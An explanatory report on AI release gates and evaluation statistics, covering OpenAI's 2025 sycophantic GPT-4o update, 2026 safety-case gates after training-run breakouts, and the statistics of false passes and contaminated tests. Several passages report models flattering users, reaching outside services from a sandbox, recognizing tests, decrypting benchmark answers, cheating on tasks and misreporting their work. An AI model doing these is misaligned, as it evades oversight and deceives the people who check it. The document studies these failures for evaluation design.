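Companies sometimes use their rivals as a reference point. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry. That could happen even if every company followed its own policy.

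### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release gate is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. It praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This account follows OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from May 2.

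The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model more sycophantic, in part because the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

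Before launch, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch were concerned about this one's changed tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

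OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the model, given good numbers but a vague unease about it. It launched because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call."

Over the next two days OpenAI watched how people used the update. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

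The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce, namely users' approval. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well on it. The lack of a sycophancy test also did damage, because missing evidence in effect counted as a pass at the launch gate.

OpenAI responded by making model behavior a formal part of its safety review. Concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, and the company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, introduce a trial phase for volunteers, and give hands-on testing more weight.

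These were the right changes, but testers often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such remark would rarely launch anything. It would be reasonable to hold a launch briefly when a tester objects, while someone turns the impression into a test. In April 2025, a few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas might well have been enough for such a test.

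### OpenAI's gates of September and November 2026

After the breakouts of 2026, OpenAI introduced a gate for reinforcement learning. Its September guidelines require a safety case before any frontier run starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI calls the full version an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet expect an argument about an AI model to be as rigorous as one about an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

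In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 lists what the document must cover. The first subject is training. People and software check the data, agents look for faulty tasks that reward cheating, and the team tracks whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior to suit them. The second is containment. The team must protect both the sandbox and the infrastructure under it, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. The third is monitoring, with a deadline for answering urgent alerts.

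Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that identifies holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that performance reviews should hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident.

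Giving each reviewer a separate veto makes a gate much stricter. If three reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a bad safety case, and they judge independently, at least one will stop it 87.5 percent of the time. If each also wrongly rejects a good case 10 percent of the time, about 27 percent of good cases will fail. In practice the three work for the same company, read the same document and know the same launch date, so they will tend to miss the same things, and their chance of stopping a bad case is probably well below 87.5 percent.

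The dissenting report is meant to help with this by putting the strongest objections in front of all three. How well it works will depend on who writes it. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed with a group prompted more original thinking than one assigned to play devil's advocate. Real disagreement may have become harder at OpenAI since October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case program. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Whichever account is right, an employee asked to write a dissenting report in November would have had both in mind.

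Approval of a run can end without a meeting. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every run that relied on that safety case. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where else it has used a misaligned model, such as to generate training data or score another model's answers. This is sensible because the fault may have spread to models with their own approvals.

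The automatic pause covers only alerts that nobody answers. On September 20, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service, OpenAI's monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. The company stopped the job about two and a half hours afterward. A deadline for acknowledging the alert would have made no difference, because someone acknowledged it almost at once. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that a serious alert is false suits this case much better.

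The November document adds a safety review before staff use and another before release. The gates require different evidence because the protections differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use the model outside the sandbox, so the review before staff use focuses on alignment, filters and monitorability. If the evidence is inadequate, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

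OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, Control Room, cuts off a model's output on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. It also has a good default, because frontier research jobs lose their model output if Control Room itself fails.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on such gates to control the speed of AI progress. His main target is a system in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. He points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He therefore expects reviewers to rely on judgment, under heavy commercial pressure to continue, and to approve dangerous models. He adds that a gate at deployment does not address the risk that a model is stolen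 earlier, and that it gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which their models might behave badly. He would prefer limits on the use of AI in AI research, including a waiting period for new models.

The objection about timing applies only partly to OpenAI's rules, because they cover training as well as deployment. The objection about judgment applies more strongly, since the company's own executives hold the vetoes. However, Westover's criticism is strongest when gates are the only safeguard. Even a safety case that only requires a team to write down how its sandbox could fail may prevent some incidents, including ones like the July break-in, where several of the weaknesses were ordinary security faults.

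### Gates before internal use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's gate before internal use is narrower than OpenAI's and, at least in its first form, very short. The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview concentrated on alignment, and a separate part of the system card describes its setup, findings and limitations. According to IST, Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behavior appeared only after the review, during monitored use by staff. This behavior involved long tasks on a network, which are hard to reproduce in a day. Passing the review should therefore have led only to limited approval, with wider access after some weeks of monitored use.

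By August, Anthropic had made its review process part of a larger argument, set out in its risk report, that resembles a safety case. The report claims, among other things, that unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from the company's own use of its models would probably be mitigated. The evidence for the second claim includes sandboxing, filters that block actions, reviews of code changes and monitoring after the fact. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is unusual because the assessment was of Claude models. Most of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which don't specify how much less likely harm would have to be for Anthropic to change its decision.

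Google DeepMind bases its gate on what a model can do. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels needs an approved safety case before general release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extended the requirement to large-scale internal deployments. Weaker models don't need a safety case for internal use, which saves a lot of work, but the gate's reliability then depends on the test that decides whether a model has reached the level and on what counts as large-scale.

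OpenAI's governance framework from May has a similar limit. It covers internal deployment only where the risk comes from models getting around human oversight. The November reviews are broader, because a model has to pass one before staff can use it outside the sandbox at all.

### Vague thresholds and the case for flexibility

SaferAI's study of 12 company policies found a median score of 18 percent, and its strongest criticism was of the parts that turn a policy into a gate. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25 percent. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them.

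The study recommends writing thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level of strength. If they can't, work pauses. The policies mostly left pauses to the company's discretion, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent.

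Governance had the largest gap between companies' typical commitments and the best ones any company made. The median score was 20 percent, while a company that copied its peers' best commitments would have scored 75 percent. Naming a person with a veto requires no scientific advance, so lack of knowledge is a poor excuse for not doing it. Lack of knowledge is a much better excuse for vague capability thresholds, because researchers still disagree about what a given test score means in the real world.

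Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some discretion over their thresholds. A precise threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, as the fixed rules on effective compute did once reasoning models arrived. Anthropic says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and it revised its policy from version 3 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. It publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders can see which commitments changed. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies also have a legal incentive, which they are less likely to advertise, to write policies that are hard to violate, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy.

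The scores call for some caution. They cover only written commitments, and they measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The scoring also involves judgment, and the criteria follow a framework that one of the study's authors helped write. The study predates OpenAI's 2026 rules, which address one of its main criticisms by naming the reviewers and giving each a veto.

The sycophancy case is a good argument for discretion, since the numbers supported launching and only the testers' judgment weighed against it. But OpenAI's executives also used discretion when they set aside warnings before the July break-in, which is an equally good argument for limiting it. A gate can address both problems by letting people's judgment add a reason to stop, while requiring anyone who waives a failed threshold to do so in writing, under their own name, with a copy to someone who isn't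 responsible for meeting the launch date.

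## Errors that come from testing repeatedly

A team can follow a gate's rules exactly and still make the wrong decision, because every test result depends partly on luck. A dangerous version may pass (a *false pass*), or a sound version may fail (a *false alarm*). Repeating a test changes the odds of both errors, and a test that developers use for long enough stops measuring what it used to.

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. These evaluations measure how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. They cover harmful requests as well as innocent questions with risky answers, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The results help Anthropic decide whether to deploy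 a model, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to provoke a failure, and none succeeds. A version that fails on 1 percent of attempts would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the team can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. After *n* attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

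If the testers do see failures, the true rate could be well above the observed one. Anthropic's developer documentation gives this example of a good safety target: a filter flags less than 0.1 percent of 10,000 outputs for toxicity. Nine flagged outputs would meet the target, but the true rate could be almost 0.16 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, the team would need to see no more than four flagged outputs.

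The retailer considers a fraud rate above 0.5 percent dangerous, and its refund assistant passes the gate if at most 4 of 2,000 fraud attempts succeed. With four successes, the true rate could be as high as 0.46 percent, and with five it could be as high as 0.53 percent, so the limit of four is just strict enough.

### How repetition changes the odds

If a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Safety tests are rarely independent. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that the benchmarks duplicated one another. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. When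 tests share similar questions, a false alarm on one tends to make false alarms on the others more likely. The chance of at least one false alarm is then below 64 percent, but several may occur at once for the same reason.

Retries make false passes more likely. A version with a 20 percent chance of passing per attempt has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5). If the team counts only the best attempt, it will probably approve this version even though it usually fails.

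The same arithmetic applies to dangerous abilities. An agent that breaks into a test network in 20 percent of attempts has a 67 percent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts, so one failed attempt is poor evidence that it can't break in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@k, from the chance that all *k* succeed, written pass^k. An agent that completes a task 75 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42 percent chance of three successes. Pass@k is the relevant measure for attacks, because an attacker needs only one success, while pass^k is more relevant to the refund assistant, which customers expect to work every time.

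Repeating a test can't correct a mistake in the test itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is probably broken. Mistakes in a test can also cause false passes. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, warns that a file left over from an earlier attempt can give an agent the answer.

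### Sharing out the risk of a false alarm

The first remedy is to set the acceptable risk for the whole series of tests instead of for each one. Suppose the retailer changes the assistant's instructions every month and so runs its gate 12 times a year. The table compares three versions of the gate. A false alarm here means withholding approval from an assistant with a true fraud rate of 0.1 percent, and a false pass means approving one with a rate of 0.5 percent.

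| Attempts and limit | False alarm in one test | At least one false alarm in 12 tests | False pass in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attempts, at most 4 successes | 5% | 48% | 3% |
| 2,000 attempts, at most 6 successes | 0.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 4,000 attempts, at most 10 successes | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |

The original limit looks good for a single test, but over a year the retailer has almost an even chance of stopping a sound assistant at least once. Raising the limit to six makes this less likely, but it also lets through more of the versions that are dangerous. To reduce both errors, the retailer has to make more attempts in each test.

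Teams also look at results while they are still coming in. Suppose the retailer compares two versions of the assistant in a pilot of 500 conversations and checks for a difference after every 100, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm at each check. The total risk of a false alarm is about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent for five separate tests because the checks share data.

*Sequential testing* divides a fixed risk of error among the planned checks. The simplest way is to allow 1 percent at each of the five checks. A method that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials accounts for the data the checks share and allows about 1.6 percent at each. Another common method is very strict at the early checks and leaves about 4 percent for the last one. For a safety test, it makes sense to pause on weaker evidence than these rules require, but to approve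 a version only when the planned test is complete.

A team that runs many tests at once can use Holm's method, which ranks the results from most to least surprising. With 20 tests, the most surprising result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.25 percent of the time (5 percent divided by 20). The limit for the next result is 5 percent divided by 19, and so on until a result misses its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either method to every comparison, including any the team would rather not report.

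Strict corrections suit a company that wants to claim an improvement, but they are less suitable for safety screening because they make real faults easier to miss. A team can instead repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new questions, and investigate fully only if the alarm recurs. This lowers the false-alarm rate of each test from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the chance of any confirmed false alarm in 20 independent tests to about 5 percent. But if each test catches a real fault 80 percent of the time, requiring two alarms lowers the detection rate to 64 percent, so the second test should be larger than the first.

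### A rule on retries

A team should write a gate's retry rule before the first result arrives. If the version hasn't changed, the attempts from every run should count. Suppose the assistant allows 9 frauds in 2,000 attempts, someone blames an unusually hard set of scripts, and a second run allows 3 in 2,000. The second run would pass on its own, but the two runs together give 12 frauds in 4,000 attempts, which is above the limit of 10 in the table.

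After a genuine repair, the team can start counting again because the earlier attempts tested a different version. However, each new version could also pass by luck. If every repair fails to fix the problem and the true fraud rate stays at 0.5 percent, the chance of a false pass is 3 percent on the first test, about 8.5 percent over three tests and 14 percent over five. This rising chance is a good reason for the retailer's gate to stop after two repairs.

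A technical fault, such as a server crash during the test, can also justify a rerun. The person who authorizes the rerun should record the fault, preferably before seeing the score, because people look much harder for faults after a bad result than after a good one.

### Comparing versions

A test can easily miss small losses that add up over a series of releases. On a test with 400 questions and scores around 90 percent, the difference between two versions has a *standard error* (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 2 points. A one-point loss between releases is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but ten such losses add up to a ten-point loss that is obvious in a comparison with the fixed reference version.

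Comparing answers question by question makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 885. From the totals alone, the 1.5-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be luck. But suppose both versions answered the same questions and their results differed on only 25, with the old version right on 20 of those and the new version right on 5. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about once in 250 tests, so the new version is almost certainly worse.

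This is a paired comparison, which Miller recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes later work that found pairing can make a test several times more powerful. If the team already uses the same questions each time, pairing only requires saving the individual answers as well as the total.

A very small test will rarely find a clear difference between two versions, so finding none doesn't show that they are equally good. The team can decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept, say one percentage point, and approve the new version only if the margin of error rules out a larger loss. If the versions disagree on 25 of 1,000 questions and the gains and losses balance, the 95 percent range for the difference is about one point either way, which barely meets that limit.

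### Related questions and false precision

All the calculations so far treat each attempt as a separate piece of evidence. But test writers often save time by rewording one question many ways. If 300 attempts come from 30 scripts with ten versions each, an assistant that resists one version of a script will probably resist the other nine.

The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each script and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones. If none of them fail, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5 percent, instead of 1 percent. If the ten versions always give the same result, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the true rate could be almost 10 percent.

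Researchers often leave out such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Messing, 2026) reports that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. With standard errors that far off, a test designed to raise false alarms 5 percent of the time would raise them 24 to 43 percent of the time. A team may therefore mistake noise for its model repeatedly getting worse and better again.

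Clustered standard errors account for the similarity between versions of a script by treating them as one group. The team can also draw random samples of scripts, keeping all the versions of each, and measure how much the score varies between samples. To check its method, the team can test the same model twice. If the software often reports a difference, the error bars are too small. Testing a model with a known fault shows whether the method can detect a real change.

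### How a test set wears out

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can score about 60 percent on average on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, if they can submit repeatedly and see only the total score each time. They first submit 100 sets of random answers and reverse all the answers in every set that scored below half. They then answer each question with whatever most of the 100 sets now say. They would still score 50 percent on new questions.

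Developers do something similar more slowly. They try a change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Some of the changes improve the system, and others only happen to suit the test's questions. After a few hundred rounds, nobody can tell from the score how much of the gain is real.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) is one of the founding works on the errors that arise when people choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results. If a team fixes all its comparisons in advance, the number of test questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it chooses them as it goes and reuses the test set without safeguards, the number of questions needed can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The paper's method adds a small amount of random noise to the results, which reduces this growth to roughly the square root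 of the number of comparisons. Doubling the test set then allows about four times as many comparisons.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies the theory to a *holdout*, questions that developers keep aside to check their work. Developers can use their practice questions freely, but can reach the holdout only through a program that compares the scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the practice score, so the developers learn nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only a number of bad ideas roughly proportional to the square of the holdout's size. The guarantee is probably weak for a product team with only a few hundred questions.

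Such a team can still use a simpler form of the idea by reporting only pass or fail, which reveals much less than exact scores. Ten pass-or-fail results have 1,024 possible combinations, so they can lead the developers to at most 1,024 different final versions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high through luck. Meta's versions presumably did differ, and trying many versions is a normal part of development. The bias comes from publishing the same score that was used to pick the winner, so a fairer procedure would be to choose the best version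 and then score it again using only new votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimates that even limited extra data from the site could improve a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test set similar to the site's questions, by up to 112 percent in relative terms. The paper attributes this gain to models becoming better suited to the site rather than better overall.

### Contaminated questions

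Test questions can also end up in a model's training data without anyone tuning the model against them. Anthropic originally wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the only puzzles it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, were those in the public training set. In November 2025 it corrected the card to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets and trained on part of the mixture. The corrected card gives scores on a semi-private set that the company had not used for training.

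A model with web access can find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information online, and its answers have appeared in papers, blog posts and software forums. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic flagged 11 problems that its multi-agent setup had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8 of them, so the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

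This contamination barely changed the score, but it might have had a larger effect on a smaller test or one where the model couldn't solve the problems on its own. The more worrying finding is that a model could identify a test and get around the encryption protecting the answers.

### Sealed and refreshed tests

The obvious protection is to keep the questions secret. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes safety results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. A developer can do the same internally by giving a secret set of questions to a separate team and using it only at major gates.

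Keeping a test secret makes it harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the questions are fair or the scoring is correct, and developers who see only a poor score learn little about what to fix. The secrecy is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's computers has to send the developer the questions and rely on it not to keep them or train on them.

Another approach is to replace questions regularly, but this costs money and makes scores harder to compare. If a good question costs $200 to write and check, replacing a fifth of a 500-question set every three months costs $20,000 each time. If the new questions are slightly harder, the score falls even when the model hasn't changed, so the team needs to keep the reference version available and run it on the new questions too.

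Shorter tests can make a sealed set last longer because each run exposes fewer questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that for several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score. This cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. But ten questions can't reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, so short tests are better for tracking general tendencies.

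### When models recognize a test

New questions don't help much if the model can tell that they are part of a test and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43 percent of the transcripts in an automated behavioral audit showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for earlier models were 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An AI investigator reviewed each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The percentages include transcripts that scored 6 or more.

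These rates don't show whether the model behaved better or worse because it suspected a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the system card for giving little indication of the effect's direction or size. The criticism is fair, because readers need both to correct the results. Anthropic also acknowledged in its August risk report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

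Comparisons between versions of a model can be distorted if the new version recognizes tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 30 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 7.3 percent. If a new version recognizes 60 percent, the measured rate falls to 4.6 percent, although the new version behaves no better in real use.

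Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

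Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But peralice also ran an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws as a control, and Fable 5.2 cheated on it. It seemed to peralice to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, so one task is weak evidence. Still, the benchmark score alone would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest.

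peralice also nearly dismissed correct alarms as false ones. When the grader flagged some of Fable's attempts as cheating, the model's own descriptions of its work made the grader look faulty. On closer inspection, Fable had misreported the numbers in its code. Anyone checking an alarm should therefore read what the model did as well as its explanation.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes tests harder for models to recognize. Developers can also run the same test with and without telling the model that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. A small gap between them is weak reassurance, because the model may have recognized the test without being told.

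### Training on failures

When a model fails a test, developers naturally train it on the failures. This can fix the fault, but it can also teach the model to behave well only in situations that look like the test. Suppose a model deletes inconvenient files in ten kinds of situation, and the test covers three of them. After training on those three, the model may get a perfect score while still deleting files in the other seven, and the team can no longer use the test to detect the problem.

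Anthropic's use of safety evaluations, as its November guidance describes it, creates some of this risk. If the company uses the same results to choose the focus of the next round of safety training and to decide whether the model is ready to deploy, the model's test scores can improve more than its safety in other situations. The company can reduce the risk by using different questions for the two purposes.

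Failures also tend to disappear on retesting, even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a team collects 100 cases that the model failed once but normally gets right half the time. An unchanged model will pass about 50 of them on the next run, so any training in between will appear to have worked. Martin adds that a test built from the current model's failures can end up measuring that model's peculiar weaknesses. He recommends combining real failures from production with cases that a person has judged to be hard, and setting some examples aside to catch overfitting.

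To find out whether a repair worked, a team can divide the kinds of failure into two groups and train on only one. If the failure rate falls from 30 to 2 percent in the trained group but only to 25 percent in the other, the model has mostly learned the examples. If both rates fall to about 2 percent, the training has probably changed something more general.

The team also needs to check that the model hasn't become too cautious. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls for counting both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as failures. Otherwise a model that refuses every question about medicine would get a perfect safety score, and further training on its failures would never correct the refusals.

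## Testing after release

A passing result applies to the version the team tested, with the users, questions and tools in the test. These change after launch, sometimes without the team doing anything. The retailer's refund assistant might pass its gate in September and in December receive thousands of questions about gifts from people who have no order number. The supplier might replace the underlying model. A colleague might add a sentence about a holiday promotion to the instructions, or connect the assistant to a tool that issues gift cards. Customers might also discover that the assistant is more likely to approve a refund when they pose as a store manager, and share the trick online, which would make fraud more common even though the system hasn't changed since it passed.

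The retailer can release new versions gradually, watch them in use, and run the full gate again only when a change or a measurement crosses a stated limit. Repeating the full gate after every change would soon become too expensive.

### Evidence from systems in use

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospitalizations. According to a summary on the website Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

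Epic had reported better accuracy. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes alone, a definition he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model had therefore probably performed worse at Michigan than Epic's figures suggested since its launch, rather than getting worse over time. The hospital could find this out only by testing the model on its own patients.

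Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The new version did so 82 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the site, and the old one 65 to 84 percent.

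To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, staff had to set the alert at a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, 13 percent of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25 percent at Emory. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before they had a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores that early. Such patients made up 30 percent of the cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, although several outside tests had found it inaccurate.

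These studies compare hospitals more than dates. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how accuracy changes as a model ages. They trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets covering flight delays, share prices, hospital waiting times and the weather. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 launches, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a later date. Accuracy declined with age in 91 percent of the combinations.

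Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to lose accuracy after a year of accurate predictions, but a simple linear model stayed accurate. For other models, the typical error stayed low while the results became more erratic.

The 91 percent figure doesn't show how large the declines were. The 128 combinations also overlap heavily, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover either delays at US airports or the prices of large US stocks. These were small models that predict a number from recent patterns. A language model that answers questions about returns probably depends less on last year's patterns, although its information about prices and policies still goes out of date.

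A team that builds on a language model also has to watch for changes the supplier makes to it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Asking the March version of GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points. The June version usually gave a one-word answer without the requested reasoning, so the same prompt made almost no difference.

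The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. In their view, the model's behavior had changed, but it hadn't lost an ability. They also criticized the coding test, which failed any answer that contained text other than code and never checked whether the code was correct.

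Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from this larger set. This only partly answers the objection, because they drew the new numbers at random, and about two thirds of the composite numbers in their range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labeled every number prime unless its last digit ruled that out would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this problem by excluding numbers with small factors.

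James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say whether either model is getting better or worse in general. But a team that relies on a model needs to know when its behavior changes, even if its abilities are intact. For example, software that needed GPT-4 to return only code could have stopped working in June.

### Releasing a new version gradually

In *shadow running*, a new version receives copies of real requests while the old version keeps answering customers. The team compares the two sets of answers, and no customer sees the new ones. This catches crashes, slow replies and mistakes on the unusual requests that real people send. The team has to disconnect the new version from any tool that changes something, or the retailer would pay some refunds twice.

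Shadow running doesn't show how people react to the new version. If the new assistant asks for an order number and the old one doesn't, the customer's next message still replies to the old one, so comparing the two from that point on is of little use. Running both versions also roughly doubles the computing cost.

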